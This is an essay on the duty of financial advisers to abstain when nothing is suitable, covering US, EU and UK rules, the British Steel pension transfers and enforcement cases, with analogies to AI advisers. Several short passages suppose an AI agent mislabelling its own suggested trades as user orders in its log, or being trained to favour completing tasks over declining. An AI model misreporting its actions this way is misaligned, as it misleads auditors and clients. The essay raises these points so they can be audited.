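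An adviser may leave out a fact only when it is irrelevant. FINRA's suitability rule, as quoted in BrokeAndBroker's *FINRA Suitability Rule and the Unsophisticated Investor*, requires a reasonable basis for the omission, "documented with specificity". In its 2019 release, the Commission wrote that a broker "should document" such a decision, and the staff later softened this to "should consider documenting". A client's refusal to answer does not make a fact irrelevant, so the retired man's debts matter just as much to the purchase of a bond he cannot sell if he won't disclose them.

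### When the adviser should decline

In a March 2022 bulletin on recommending types of account, such as brokerage or retirement accounts, the SEC staff first said that an adviser without the necessary client information should generally decline to make a recommendation. They repeated this for investments in the 2023 bulletin.

The bulletins have no legal force, and the Commission has neither approved nor disapproved them, so an adviser can break only the rule behind them. Some lawyers doubt that the 2023 bulletin only restates that rule. Michael, Cruz and Harris-Dyer (2023) write in *Takeaways From SEC Staff's Latest Reg BI Expansion* that several portions "appear designed to impose heightened requirements".

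The SEC staff's advice to decline goes further than the Commission's own wording. The 2019 release, which the staff quote in the notes to their 2023 bulletin, tells a broker with missing information to "carefully consider" whether he understands the customer well enough, but not what to do if he doesn't. Still, the advice follows clearly from the binding rule, which requires a reasonable basis in the client's profile. The staff's suggestion that investment advisers compare alternatives in the same way as brokers has less support, because it extends statements that the Commission made only about brokers.

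The staff warn against recommending the best of an unsuitable menu, and they also expect a professional with a short menu to be familiar with every product on it. An investment adviser who gives continuing advice should also ask periodically whether the menu is wide enough for his clients. The bulletin on accounts applies the same warning to a broker whose licence lets him offer only brokerage accounts. If a client needs something else, he may not recommend a brokerage account just because it is all he can sell. By analogy, the developer who decides which products an AI adviser can access should review that choice when the adviser repeatedly has to decline to make a recommendation.

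### The client who wanted the risk

Brokers who lose on the facts often argue that the client wanted the investment. The SEC rejected this defence long before Regulation Best Interest. In Stein's case, the SEC summarised its decision in *John M. Reynolds* (1992) as holding that a broker had to abstain from recommendations inconsistent with the customer's finances, whether or not the customer wanted to trade aggressively.

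Klein sold securities from branches of Great Western Bank, where he said most depositors were at least 62. One customer, Myrtle Frampton, was 83 and legally blind, and had $200,000. She told him she had never owned securities and asked repeatedly whether she would get all her money back. He said she would, and she put $15,629.40 into notes from McDonald's and Eastman Kodak paying about 17 percent. He had not told her that the notes would be repaid in New Zealand dollars, and she lost about $4,000.

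James, the receptionist, wanted good-quality investments and bought $13,265.75 of notes issued by the airline TWA. Klein's list of bonds described the interest and face value as "guaranteed by the issuing corporation", which means only that the borrower has promised to repay its own debt. TWA later entered bankruptcy. Lillian Towster, an 80-year-old teacher about to retire, told Klein she wanted to preserve her capital. He put half of her $108,000 into a fund of high-yield bonds, which pay more because their issuers are more likely to default. When she asked whether the package was safe, he said he "wouldn't recommend it if it wasn't". She sold her $54,000 stake in the fund for about $47,000.

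Klein argued that all three women had wanted a higher yield than bank deposits paid. The SEC replied that it would not be surprised if they had, since he had not properly explained that higher returns carry more risk. They had also asked for safety or quality, and he could not follow one wish and ignore the other. He also argued that the sums were small parts of their savings. The SEC disagreed and added that being able to afford a loss does not make an investment suitable. It upheld his $150,000 fine and six-month suspension.

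Chase's case is a better test of consent than Klein's, because Klein's customers never knowingly agreed to the risk. Chase said that Horvath wanted to concentrate on a single promising stock, that he had explained the danger, and that she had changed her objectives to growth and speculation. The only evidence for the change was his own testimony and a form in his handwriting. He lost even though the SEC was willing to assume that she had agreed.

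By May 1996, Chase had put Horvath's entire account into the Female Health Company, a start-up that made a female condom and had never earned an operating profit. He then had her borrow to buy more. When she closed the account in February 1997, she had $104,110 left. The SEC wrote that his recommendations had to fit her finances and needs, even if she went along with them. She had almost no income, and nearly everything she owned was in that account. The SEC upheld a $25,000 fine and a one-year suspension.

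If Horvath did ask for speculation, her request was evidence of her willingness to take risks, which belongs in her profile, but not of her ability to bear a loss. The SEC went further in *Charles W. Eye* (1991), which it quoted against Chase, saying that a broker must advise a customer of limited means against pursuing growth to the extent that this conflicts with her needs, even if she is eager. On that view, an adviser who declines to recommend a speculative investment but does not advise against it may have done too little.

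Regulation Best Interest has kept this position. In published answers, the SEC staff say that a broker is still bound by the rule when a client's representative, such as a trustee who is not a finance professional, certifies that he is not relying solely on the broker's advice, because retail customers cannot waive the rule. The rule protects even a stockbroker who gets a recommendation for her own savings.

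### May an adult not take her own risks?

One objection is that adults may gamble with their own money, and that a regulator who overrides a competent client's informed choice treats her as a child. Horvath's case supports this objection. She was studying economics, and for much of 1995 she had been withdrawing about $4,500 a month. At that rate $309,000 lasts less than six years, before any investment return. Chase said he told her either to stop withdrawing money or to change her objectives. A person in her position might think it over and prefer a small chance of lasting wealth to a slow but certain decline.

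This argument could also support caution, since a client who is running out of money can least afford to lose what is left. But she might reasonably reject that caution, because it rests on a judgment about how she should live.

The rule restricts the adviser and leaves the client free. Horvath could have chosen the stock herself and placed an unsolicited order, meaning one her broker had not recommended. Regulation Best Interest leaves clients the same freedom, and SEC staff take the same approach to opening accounts. A client's preference alone cannot justify recommending an account, but if she directs the firm to open one against its advice, the firm need not refuse. The staff suggest that the firm record why it went ahead. She still cannot get the adviser's endorsement, which has value to her only because he is not free to give it to everyone who asks.

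This answer has limits, because a client who wants to speculate may also want help doing it sensibly, and an adviser who must abstain can't tell her which of two bad bonds is less bad. Some products are also hard to buy without a broker. L Bonds weren't traded on a market, so a client who wanted them needed a firm willing to take her order.

The rule leaves the adviser some room to respect the client's taste for risk. In Chase's case, the SEC accepted that putting some money into more speculative investments might have been justified, but objected to putting everything into one stock. The amount of room depends on the client's means. In *Gordon Scott Venters* (1993), the SEC ruled against a broker who had recommended a $2,300 investment in a loss-making company to a 75-year-old widow. She was interested in speculative shares but had no more than $35,000.

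Because customers are free to place unsolicited orders, brokers also have a reason to label their own recommendations as unsolicited. Some of Horvath's trade confirmations described her purchases as "unsolicited", although Chase admitted that he had recommended every one. An AI agent's action log could be wrong in the same way if the agent suggested a stock, the user replied "fine" and the software recorded the purchase as the customer's own order. An auditor would need the conversation before the trade to tell whose idea the investment was.

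## The European rule against recommending when nothing is suitable

Article 54 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565 explicitly requires firms to recommend nothing when nothing is suitable, a duty that American brokers have to infer from a general condition. The regulation supplies the detail for the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which governs investment firms across the EU. The article covers both investment advice and portfolio management, in which a firm trades for a client without asking her about each trade.

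Article 54, *Assessment of suitability and suitability reports*, requires the firm to have a reasonable basis for thinking that a transaction meets the client's objectives, including her risk tolerance, that she can afford the losses it might bring, and that she has enough knowledge and experience to understand its risks.

Paragraph 8 forbids a firm to recommend anything if it lacks the information for these tests. Paragraph 10 forbids it to recommend anything, or to trade, if nothing is suitable for the client. Paragraph 9 requires policies to ensure that the firm understands the products it selects and considers whether an equivalent product would do, taking cost and complexity into account. The article has no separate ban on recommending a product the firm doesn't understand, but the result should be the same, because the firm could hardly have a reasonable basis for recommending it.

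### When information is missing

Suppose Marta, a nurse in Turin, has €60,000 and asks her bank how to invest it. She is saving for a flat but does not say when she hopes to buy. One of the bank's products is a seven-year bond that is hard to sell before it matures.

Under paragraph 8, the bank may not recommend the bond to her yet. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, states in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) that the information a firm needs includes how long the client is prepared to hold an investment that is hard to sell. The guidelines are not law, but national regulators and firms must make every effort to follow them.

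Paragraph 8 allows no exceptions, whereas SEC staff advise an American firm in the bank's position to "generally decline". A European firm can decide what information is necessary, but it may not lower the standard of suitability. ESMA lets it collect less information for a simple product than for a complex one, and less for advice on a small part of the client's savings than for advice on everything she owns. A developer could likewise list the facts an AI adviser must have before recommending each type of product. Ordinary software could then block a recommendation when one of those facts was missing.

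ESMA also says that questionnaires should generally not let clients skip questions, particularly about their finances. But a client who does not know what she spends each month may type €1,000 just to reach the next page. Paragraph 8 then no longer seems to bar a recommendation, because the firm has an answer, but the firm knows no more about her than before. An AI adviser could do better by accepting "I don't know" and helping her find out, or by declining to recommend anything that depends on the figure.

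### Getting reliable answers

Paragraph 7 requires firms to take reasonable steps to make sure that client information is reliable, and it makes four of those steps compulsory. The firm must:

- make clients aware of the importance of accurate, up-to-date answers;
- use tools, such as risk questionnaires, that suit its clients, and correct for the tools' limitations;
- ask questions that clients are likely to understand and that capture what the firm needs to know; and
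- check that the answers are consistent, for instance by looking for obvious inaccuracies.

Under Article 55, the firm may then rely on the answers unless it knows, or ought to know, that they are "manifestly" out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. If Marta gives a plausible salary for a nurse, the bank probably does not need to ask for her payslips.

Clients' judgments about themselves are less reliable. A person who has never owned a bond may sincerely believe that she understands bonds. ESMA wants firms to replace such questions with ones about facts and concrete choices:

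| Subject | Question to avoid | Better approach |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and return | Do you understand how they are related? | Show graphs, or good and bad scenarios |
| Product knowledge | Do you know enough about this kind of product? | Set multiple-choice questions with a right answer |
| Experience | Do you feel experienced enough? | Ask which products she knows, and how often and how recently she has traded them |
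| Means | Do you have enough money to invest? | Ask about her regular income and her debts |
| Attitude to loss | Are you comfortable with risk? | Ask how large a loss she would accept over a given period |

Marta might tell the bank that she is comfortable with risk, and then that she could accept a loss of €3,000 at most. If she put all her savings into a share fund and it fell by 20 percent, she would lose €12,000. The bank would learn that the fund was wrong for her only by asking how large a loss she could accept.

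ESMA thinks clients may be more likely to overestimate their knowledge when they deal with an automated system and have little human contact. It therefore considers these precautions particularly important for robo-advice, its term for advice or portfolio management through an automated tool that clients use. A language model would fit that definition if an investment firm used it to advise clients. ESMA also tells firms not to predict a client's experience from assumptions. If a firm fills in answers from a client's past transactions, it must use objective and reliable data and let her correct the answers. A model should not conclude that Marta has traded for years just because she uses the word "yield" correctly.

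Clients also give contradictory answers. ESMA's examples are a client with little experience and an aggressive attitude to risk, and a cautious client with ambitious goals. The firm should look at the answers as a whole and contact the client to resolve any contradiction that matters. An automated tool can alert the client to the contradiction and suggest that she reconsider her answers, or flag it for the firm's staff.

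If the tool alerts Marta that her target return does not fit the loss she is willing to accept, she can decide which of the two to change. But an alert that she needs a higher risk score to buy the bank's bond shows her that she can get it by changing her answers. ESMA warns that clients may be encouraged to give certain answers to get access to unsuitable products.

Joint clients can contradict each other too. Marta might be investing with a partner who has traded options for years. If the bank averaged their experience and treated them as a moderately experienced couple, ESMA considers that unlikely to comply with the law. When the bank assesses two clients separately and finds significant differences, it should go by the person with less experience, weaker finances or more conservative aims. It may also adopt a policy of not advising such couples.

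The firm cannot pass responsibility for these judgments to the client or the software. Article 54 makes the firm responsible for the assessment even when an electronic system produces the recommendation. ESMA adds that firms should not ask a client to confirm that a product suits her, and that a disclaimer does not change what service the firm is providing. It also tells firms to test their algorithms regularly, to document the test cases and results, and to have a way of dealing with errors, which can include suspending advice. If the bank found that its tool had been reading "two years" as "twelve years", it should suspend the tool's advice to all clients until the error was fixed.

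### Trading without asking

Paragraph 10 bans a firm from recommending or deciding to trade when nothing is suitable. The ban on deciding to trade is aimed at portfolio managers, whose work is more like an AI agent's than an adviser's is. Marta can turn down bad advice, but if a manager is investing her money, she may find out about a bad purchase only afterwards.

Suppose she has authorised the bank to invest her €60,000 in shares and long-term bonds. Half of it is already in shares when she calls to say that she has found a flat and will need all the money in two months. The manager may not invest the other half, because nothing he is allowed to buy is suitable. He would probably also have to sell the shares, because recital 87, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, calls for a suitability assessment of decisions to hold as well as decisions to buy or sell. An AI agent that did nothing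 when in doubt would correctly leave the cash uninvested, but it would also leave the shares unsold.

Paragraph 8 mentions recommending but not trading. Read literally, it would stop the bank from recommending a fund to a client whose plans the bank did not know, but not from buying the fund for her. The drafters probably did not intend this, since other parts of the article require a reasonable basis for every transaction a manager makes. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces Britain's version of these rules, and guidance in its *COBS 9A.2 Assessing suitability* (2025) assumes that missing information can bar a firm from trading as well as from recommending. Anyone writing a similar rule for AI agents should make both bans cover recommending and trading.

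The FCA also treats a manager's request for wider authority as a recommendation. If Marta's manager wants to ask her to let him trade options, he must first assess whether that would suit her. The same principle would be useful for AI agents, which can ask users for new permissions at any time. A user who approves such a request is accepting advice about how much risk to take, though she may think she is only changing a setting.

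### Advice not to buy

A bank that tells Marta not to buy its bond has given her investment advice. ESMA says that every recommendation must be suitable, including a recommendation not to buy, hold or sell. In the American roof case, advice to leave money in the bank might have fallen outside the rules because cash is not a security. European firms would find that argument harder to make, because advice not to buy a bond is still about the bond.

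A retail client who receives advice must also receive a written suitability report. An official answer reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal information service, confirms that this applies to advice not to buy. The report must outline the advice and explain how it suits the client's objectives and circumstances, with reference to the length of the investment and the client's knowledge and experience, attitude to risk and capacity for loss. Marta's report might record that she needs the money in two years, that the bond lasts for seven, and that she could not count on being able to sell it early.

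A negative recommendation therefore leaves a record that others can check. If the bank sold Marta the bond a month later, her file would contain both the report and the order. The report could also reveal over-refusal, for example if a two-year government bond would have suited her and the bank never considered it.

However, a bank that declines to advise Marta because she has not answered its questions has made no recommendation, so Article 54 does not appear to require a report. A bank could therefore avoid writing reports by giving up early on clients with small savings or complicated lives. An AI adviser can record its refusals with almost no effort, so there is little reason to leave such cases out of the log.

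Article 54 also requires a firm to collect information on both investments before recommending that a client switch from one to the other, and to be able to show that the benefits exceed the costs. Suppose a client holds €50,000 in a fund that charges 1.5 percent a year, and an otherwise identical fund charges 0.9 percent. Switching would save her about €300 a year, but if the switch cost 2 percent, or €1,000, she would need more than three years to recover that cost. If she needed the money in two years, switching would leave her about €400 worse off, so the firm should advise her to keep the more expensive fund.

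### Three unsuitable purchases

In *Suitability and appropriateness* (2016), the regulator ESMA describes three hypothetical cases to explain what a firm should do if a client wants something unsuitable.

In Case 1, a firm has a contract to sell another company's products. A client asks for advice, and the firm knows those products would be unsuitable for him. Although nothing in his life has changed, the firm raises his risk profile, which makes the products match it on paper, and then recommends them.

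In Case 2, the firm needs funding and wants to sell a product it has issued itself. It knows the product does not suit the client, so instead of formally recommending it, the firm talks up its advantages until he decides to buy "at his own initiative". He then loses the protection of a suitability assessment. If the product is complex, the firm need only carry out an appropriateness test, in which it checks whether he has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. It need not check whether he can afford the loss or will need the money soon. For simpler products, the firm can provide an execution-only service without even that test.

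In Case 3, a client contacts the firm and asks whether to buy product A or product B. The firm has no particular interest in selling either one. It finds that only B is suitable and recommends it, but the client insists on A. ESMA calls this an insistent client and allows the sale. The firm must tell him clearly that A is not suitable and explain the risks. It can then carry out his order, with an appropriateness test if A is complex.

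ESMA calls the firm's conduct in the first two cases clearly incorrect. In both, the firm already knows it should abstain, so a better questionnaire would not help. The firm evades the ban by changing either the client's profile or the label on the sale.

ESMA lets firms go further than a warning. If national law permits, a firm with a serious conflict of interest, such as one selling its own bonds, may refuse to let clients buy the bonds through an execution service after finding that the bonds are unsuitable for them. ESMA adds that firms could adopt similar arrangements for insistent clients. The case for a block is strongest where there is a conflict, because the firm's claim that the client insisted is then least credible. It is weaker in Case 3, where the firm gains nothing from the client's choice and he has heard the argument against it.

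A client can set aside one kind of preference to receive a recommendation. A 2021 amendment requires EU firms to ask clients about their sustainability preferences, such as a minimum share of environmentally sustainable investments. If no suitable product meets those preferences, ESMA says the client may adapt them for that piece of advice, and the firm must document her decision. She cannot adapt her ability to bear losses in the same way. Marta could therefore accept a bond that is less green than she wanted, but the bank could not recommend one that might leave her without the flat, even if she were willing to overlook the danger.

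### What the records can reveal

Files from Case 2 and Case 3 may look much alike, since both could show that the firm judged a product unsuitable and the client then ordered it. ESMA therefore requires firms to keep records that let them retrace each step of their dealings with a client and demonstrate whose idea the transaction was.

Under Recital 85 of MiFID II, a service is at the client's initiative unless she asks for it in response to a personalised communication from the firm that invites her to make a specific transaction or is meant to influence her to do so. A general advertisement does not count as personalised, but much of what a chatbot tells a client about her own money would. If a firm's chatbot had praised a bond to Marta, the firm could therefore hardly claim that she ordered it at her own initiative.

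Firms must also review their records periodically. In the 2016 answer and the later guidelines, ESMA identifies several warning patterns:

- Clients repeatedly move from advice to execution services, supposedly at their own initiative.
- A client's profile changes close to the date of a transaction, without a real change in her situation.
- A profile changes too often, or again soon after the last change, especially in the days before a recommended investment.

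The guidelines suggest that firms report suspicious profile changes to internal control staff. None of these patterns proves misconduct, because Marta might inherit €100,000, update her profile on Monday and reasonably invest on Thursday.

Comparing many clients can help a bank detect whether its staff are nudging clients to buy products it judged unsuitable. Suppose a bank judged its own bond unsuitable for 200 clients and 60 of them bought it anyway, but only 6 of 200 similar clients bought other companies' bonds that the bank had judged unsuitable for them. The clients may have trusted the bank's name, or its bond may have paid more interest. Staff may also have nudged them, and the bank should read the conversations to find out.

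ESMA invented its three cases, so they are not evidence of how often firms break the rules. The reports on negative advice could provide some evidence. A bank that held 5,000 consultations in a year and never advised against a purchase would need to explain why. But many negative reports would not prove that a bank was obeying the rule, since it might be turning away clients it could have served.

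### The rules now in force

Britain kept a copy of the regulation when it left the EU. Since October 23, 2025, the rules for investment firms have been in the FCA's handbook, where the ban on recommending or trading when nothing is suitable has almost the same wording as the EU's. If a firm cannot recommend anything because it lacks information, the client may still ask it to arrange a deal. The FCA's guidance is that the firm should then get written confirmation of her instructions and keep her best interests in mind.

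The EU came close to changing its rules in 2026. Its Retail Investment Strategy, which the Commission proposed in 2023, was meant to encourage more people to invest and to protect them better. The Parliament and the member states' negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2025. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *Council of EU and EP reach provisional agreement on proposed retail investment*, advisers would no longer have had to assess clients' knowledge and experience before recommending diversified, non-complex and cost-efficient products. This would have made it easier to recommend a cheap global share fund to a beginner, but the fund would still have been unsuitable for Marta because she needs the money in two years.

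When the European Commission sent its *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026), before the final vote, it expected the new rules to apply from July 2029. But in November 2026 the Parliament rejected the directive by 300 votes to 286, as the German newspaper Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte* reported. Some opponents objected that it would add bureaucracy without protecting investors any better. René Repasi, who leads the German Social Democrats in the Parliament, also criticised the lack of a ban on commissions that banks and insurers pay to those who sell their products. Article 54 therefore remains in force without the proposed exemption.

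The *Plenary round-up* (EPRS, 2026), a note by the Parliament's research service, reports that the directive is now with the Council, which represents the member states. In early December, *EU Friday* (Mulder, 2026), a newsletter sharply critical of the financial industry, described a paper that proposed reviving a reduced version. This version would drop a test of whether commissions benefit clients, distributors' checks on value for money, comparisons with similar products, and an annual statement of what commissions had cost. None of these cuts concerns the duty to abstain, so such a revival would probably leave paragraphs 8 and 10 unchanged.

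## British Steel pensions: advice that starts from staying put

The American and European rules forbid unsuitable recommendations but set no default answer. British guidance sets one for the decision to give up a defined benefit pension, which pays a guaranteed income for life based on the worker's salary and years of service. A member who has not started to draw the pension can usually swap it for a lump sum, which she must then invest through another pension. The FCA tells advisers to start by assuming that this swap is unsuitable. This guidance was already in place in 2017 and 2018, when thousands of steelworkers gave up guaranteed pensions, nearly all after taking professional advice.

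### The choice at British Steel

Tata Steel UK sponsored the British Steel Pension Scheme, which had about 130,000 members. By 2017 the company could not support the scheme and stay solvent, and in August the Pensions Regulator allowed it to separate from the scheme. Members had until December 22 to choose between a new scheme, which offered similar benefits with smaller future increases, and the old one, which was due to enter the Pension Protection Fund. The Fund takes over the schemes of insolvent employers and typically pays somewhat less. About 44,000 members who no longer earned benefits but had not started drawing them could also leave with a lump sum. If their pension was worth more than £30,000, they had to take regulated advice first.

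The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022) found that 7,834 members left, taking £2.8 billion with them, an average of about £365,000 each. In the previous ten years, an average of 166 members had left each year.

One of the 7,834, whom the auditors call John, had worked for the company for 38 years and had a pension worth £600,000. His adviser offered him rugby tickets and a night away if he transferred. The adviser did not ask about John's finances, family or retirement plans, and guaranteed that the new pension would not lose money. John signed after two 20-minute meetings. By 2020 his pension had lost £80,000.

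The FCA later reviewed 192 files on British Steel transfers and 377 from the whole market for defined benefit transfers:

| Verdict on the advice | British Steel | Whole market |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 21% | 55% |
| Unclear | 32% | 28% |
| Unsuitable | 47% | 17% |

"Unclear" means the file did not contain enough information to judge the advice. Some advisers in these cases may have known more than they wrote down, but others probably recommended a transfer without knowing enough about the client, when they should have abstained.

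Later evidence supports the estimate for unsuitable advice. When the FCA made firms review their own remaining cases, the firms rated 49 percent of their advice unsuitable, according to the FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024). The firms had a financial incentive to be lenient, because they might have to compensate the client in each case they rated unsuitable.

Asking members what they thought of their advisers would not have exposed the unsuitable advice. In a 2017 survey, 263 of the 288 members who answered the question believed their adviser had acted in their best interests. Many distrusted Tata and had heard rumours that the Pension Protection Fund would cost them money, so an adviser who helped them leave seemed to be on their side. The FCA told the National Audit Office that advisers had given too much weight to members' wish to transfer and too little to the income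 they would need in retirement. High user ratings would be equally weak evidence that an AI adviser's advice was suitable.

### Bad advice without a loss

In March 2026 the FCA put redress at about £106 million for 1,870 former members, or roughly £57,000 each. Some did not recover all their losses. If an adviser's firm had failed, a national compensation scheme paid instead, up to £50,000 or £85,000 depending on when the firm failed. By early 2022 those limits had cost members £18 million.

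The FCA estimated in 2024 that another 1,744 people had received unsuitable advice but no redress, because they were no worse off. To calculate redress, a firm works out what it would cost today to buy the income the member gave up, and subtracts what is in the member's new pension. Suppose a steelworker gave up £15,000 a year. If that income costs £450,000 to buy and he has £400,000, the firm owes him £50,000. If interest rates then rise, the same income might cost only £350,000, and the firm would owe him nothing. Judging the advice only by its results would have missed nearly half of the people the FCA counted as badly advised.

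### A burden of proof on leaving

Under the FCA's *COBS 19.1 Pension transfers, conversions, and opt-outs*, part of its handbook for firms, an adviser should start by assuming that a transfer will not be suitable, and should change that view only if they can "clearly demonstrate, on contemporary evidence" that it is in the client's best interests. The passage is guidance on how to meet the binding suitability rules, not a separate rule.

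A neutral adviser would compare staying with leaving and recommend whichever looked better. Suppose 100 members ask him for advice, and leaving is right for 10 of them. If he has no bias and judges each case correctly 80 percent of the time, he will tell 8 of those 10 to leave, but also 18 of the other 90. So 18 of his 26 recommendations to leave will be wrong.

The presumption corrects for this. In the example, the odds are nine to one against leaving before the adviser reads the client's file. His judgment is right four times as often as it is wrong, so if he thinks the client should leave, the odds are still nine to four against.

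Even odds that a transfer is right would not justify recommending it, because a transfer is permanent, while a member who stays can often reconsider. If a wrong transfer costs £80,000 and wrongly staying costs £20,000, the adviser should recommend leaving only when he is more than 80 percent sure it is right. If he starts from a one in ten chance that a client should leave, he would need evidence that is 36 times as likely to appear for a client who should leave as for one who should stay.

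An adviser could reach the same answers by ranking the options neutrally, without a presumption in favour of staying, but he would have to judge correctly how rarely transfers were right and how much weight irreversible losses deserved, all while an eager client pressed him to say yes. The presumption also settles cases in which he knows too little, because missing information counts against leaving. With a neutral ranking, he would have to guess.

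Under the handbook, the adviser's proof should cover how much the client values certainty of income, what she will realistically need in retirement, whether she might spend the money in an unplanned way, and whether she could reach her goals without transferring. He must also compare the lump sum with the cost of buying the same income. If the scheme offers £365,000 and the income would cost £480,000, she can see that she would be giving up £115,000 of value. Before recommending a transfer, he must seek evidence that she can show she understands the risks, so a signed form should not be enough.

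Full transfer advice must end in a recommendation, so an adviser who cannot justify leaving will normally advise the client to stay. At British Steel it was unclear what staying meant, because nobody could keep the old pension on its old terms and members who did nothing ended up in the Pension Protection Fund. Under guidance the FCA added in 2020, advisers in this position should base a provisional analysis on the replacement scheme, state their assumptions, and finalise the recommendation only when the terms are certain. A developer who tells an AI agent to leave things alone when in doubt should likewise make it check what will happen if it does nothing.

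The developer should also check that there is good reason to favour the default. Staying is usually right for defined benefit pensions because other investments can hardly match a guaranteed income for life. There would be much less reason to favour staying put for a 30-year-old with all her savings in a current account.

### Paid only for one answer

The presumption did not stop the bad advice at British Steel. It stayed in force throughout, but most advisers had a financial reason to ignore it. In June 2017, just as demand was growing, the FCA proposed replacing the presumption with a milder statement that keeping the guaranteed pension would probably be best for most people. It dropped the plan in March 2018, citing "significant evidence of unsuitable advice", as Godfrey reports in *Unsuitable advice prompts FCA U-turn on DB transfer assumption*.

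Under contingent charging, an adviser earned a fee only if the client transferred. In its calculations, the FCA assumed a typical fee of 2 percent on a pension worth £350,000, or £7,000, for 20 to 25 hours of work. An adviser with ten clients, only one of whom should transfer, would earn £7,000 for honest advice and £70,000 for advising all ten to transfer. With a flat fee of £3,000 per client, he would earn £30,000 whatever he recommended. The FCA estimates that 79 percent of the British Steel members who took advice went on to transfer.

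Contingent charging let clients who could not afford to pay in advance get advice, and the fees of those who transferred covered the work done for those who stayed. Although it gave advisers an incentive to recommend transfers, the FCA held back from a ban in October 2018, saying the evidence did not show that it was the main driver of the problem, Ellis reports in *FCA delays decision on DB transfer contingent charging ban*. Contingent charging was common across the market, so it cannot by itself explain why British Steel files were so much worse than others. Many firms advising British Steel members were also inexperienced and working against a deadline.

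In June 2020 the FCA decided to ban contingent charging, although the people and firms it consulted had split evenly on a ban. In *PS20/6 Pension transfer advice*, it called the practice an "obvious conflict of interest". Since October 1, 2020, firms have had to charge the same for transfer advice whatever they recommend. They may still charge on a contingent basis if a client cannot afford the full fee and either is in serious financial difficulty or has an illness likely to cause death before age 75.

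Even with the ban, advisers can gain when a client leaves, because she may pay for continuing advice for 20 or 30 years. A charge of 0.5 percent a year on a £365,000 pension would bring in £1,825 annually. Partly for this reason, the FCA handbook has a second presumption, about where the money should go. If the client has a workplace pension that accepts transfers, the adviser should assume that its standard fund, which needs little continuing advice, would suit her better than a private pension. Her wish for a wider choice of investments is not enough to rebut this.

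An AI adviser earns no fee, but its operator might earn one on each trade, and training may reward the model for completing a task over declining it. A developer who writes a presumption of staying put into the model's instructions should therefore look for any incentives to recommend the opposite.

### The case against Darren Reynolds

Darren Reynolds owned and managed Active Wealth, a small advice firm that went into liquidation in February 2018. The FCA estimates that he advised more than 670 customers, including 150 British Steel members, to put money into investments he knew were unsuitable (MoneyAge, *FCA bans and fines two advisers for 'dishonest' pension transfer advice*).

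According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2026), Reynolds persuaded members to leave the steel scheme when he knew this was not in their interests. He then put customers' pensions into a portfolio of mini-bonds and took £1,014,976 in prohibited commissions, which he disguised by routing them through companies connected to him. He falsified application forms to make the portfolio look suitable and misled some customers about exit fees. By August 2022, the compensation scheme had paid more than £17.6 million to over 470 of his customers. At least 231 of them had lost more than the £50,000 it could pay each customer.

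In 2023 the FCA decided to ban him from financial services and fine him about £2.2 million. He challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal, arguing that the FCA had acted too late and had miscalculated the penalty. He did not dispute the substance of the findings. In December 2025 the tribunal rejected the argument about delay and adjusted only the interest on the penalty. It called him "a corrupt and dishonest man lacking integrity". On January 12, 2026, the FCA imposed the ban and a final penalty of £2,037,892.

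Reynolds's files contained the suitability reports that the rules require, but he had written them to make bad advice look good. His commissions were better evidence of why he had recommended the portfolio. An auditor should likewise compare an AI adviser's written reasons with its action log and with what its operator earned.

The FCA considers Reynolds's misconduct the worst of the British Steel cases. But in *British Steel Pension Scheme*, a page on its enforcement work, it attributes most of the other cases to a serious lack of competence.

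### Proving it afterwards

A regulator who wants to punish an adviser must prove that the adviser was wrong, even though the adviser had to prove the case for leaving. This difference reduced two fines by roughly 90 percent or more in the Upper Tribunal's *Richard Brian Fenech & Anor v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), a case outside the steel scheme. Heather Dunne had advised clients to transfer, usually without knowing which pension their money would go into or what the charges would be. The FCA treated all her advice as non-compliant for that reason.

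The tribunal read 16 of her files and found the advice suitable in ten and unsuitable in six. The missing information would not have changed the result in any of them. Because the sample was so small, the tribunal could say only that between 18 and 62 percent of all her clients had probably received unsuitable advice. The judges used the lower figure because the FCA had to prove its case. In July 2026 they cut her fine from £399,817 to £41,230. They also cut the fine for Fenech, who had failed to supervise her properly, from £270,646 to £16,046. They upheld both bans because the two had dishonestly given the FCA a backdated agreement.

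Dunne was still wrong to advise without the information, and the tribunal called her method unreasonable. But a test that fails every recommendation made with a fact missing measures how carefully the adviser worked, and it can greatly overstate how many clients should have received different advice. An auditor of an AI adviser should record separately whether the adviser had the facts it needed and whether its recommendation was right, and should review far more than 16 cases.

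A much simpler check, the transfer rate, could have warned of the problem at British Steel. If most transfers are unsuitable, most advice should be to stay, so a rate of 79 percent ought to have prompted questions. But the FCA did not collect the figures in 2017. The scheme's trustees and administrators knew how many members had asked to transfer, and only five of the roughly 369 advice firms were large enough for regular contact with the regulator. In March 2026 the Complaints Commissioner, who reviews complaints against the FCA, upheld a complaint that it could have done more to prevent or reduce the steelworkers' losses, according to the Commissioner's *FAQs BSPS*. The FCA had rejected the complaint and declined to change its decision.

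A high transfer rate is a reason to read the files, but it does not prove that the advice was bad. The FCA (2026) reports that Dunne advised about 92 percent of her clients to leave the scheme, yet most of the advice in the sample was suitable. Clients who are likely to benefit from leaving may be the ones who seek out a transfer specialist.

### Advice that cannot say yes

Along with the ban, the FCA introduced a cheaper service called abridged advice. The adviser asks about the client's finances and her attitude to risk, as in full advice, but he does not compare the lump sum with the cost of replacing her income or consider where the money would go. He can then only advise her not to transfer or tell her that he cannot judge without full advice. If he cannot judge, he must check whether she wants full advice and understands what it will cost.

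Suppose a 52-year-old steelworker has no other savings, a husband who depends on her income, and a strong dislike of uncertainty. Her adviser can tell her to stay in her current scheme without analysing any other pension. If she were single and seriously ill, with plenty of other savings, a transfer might make sense, but the adviser would have to do the full analysis to find out.

As with the roof repair, a few facts can be enough to advise against a transfer. Abridged advice also limits the harm a careless adviser can do. He may wrongly tell someone to stay, but he cannot move her pension, because no firm may arrange a transfer based on abridged advice. An "unclear" result does not mean that leaving is better, since the FCA expects that full advice could still be to stay.

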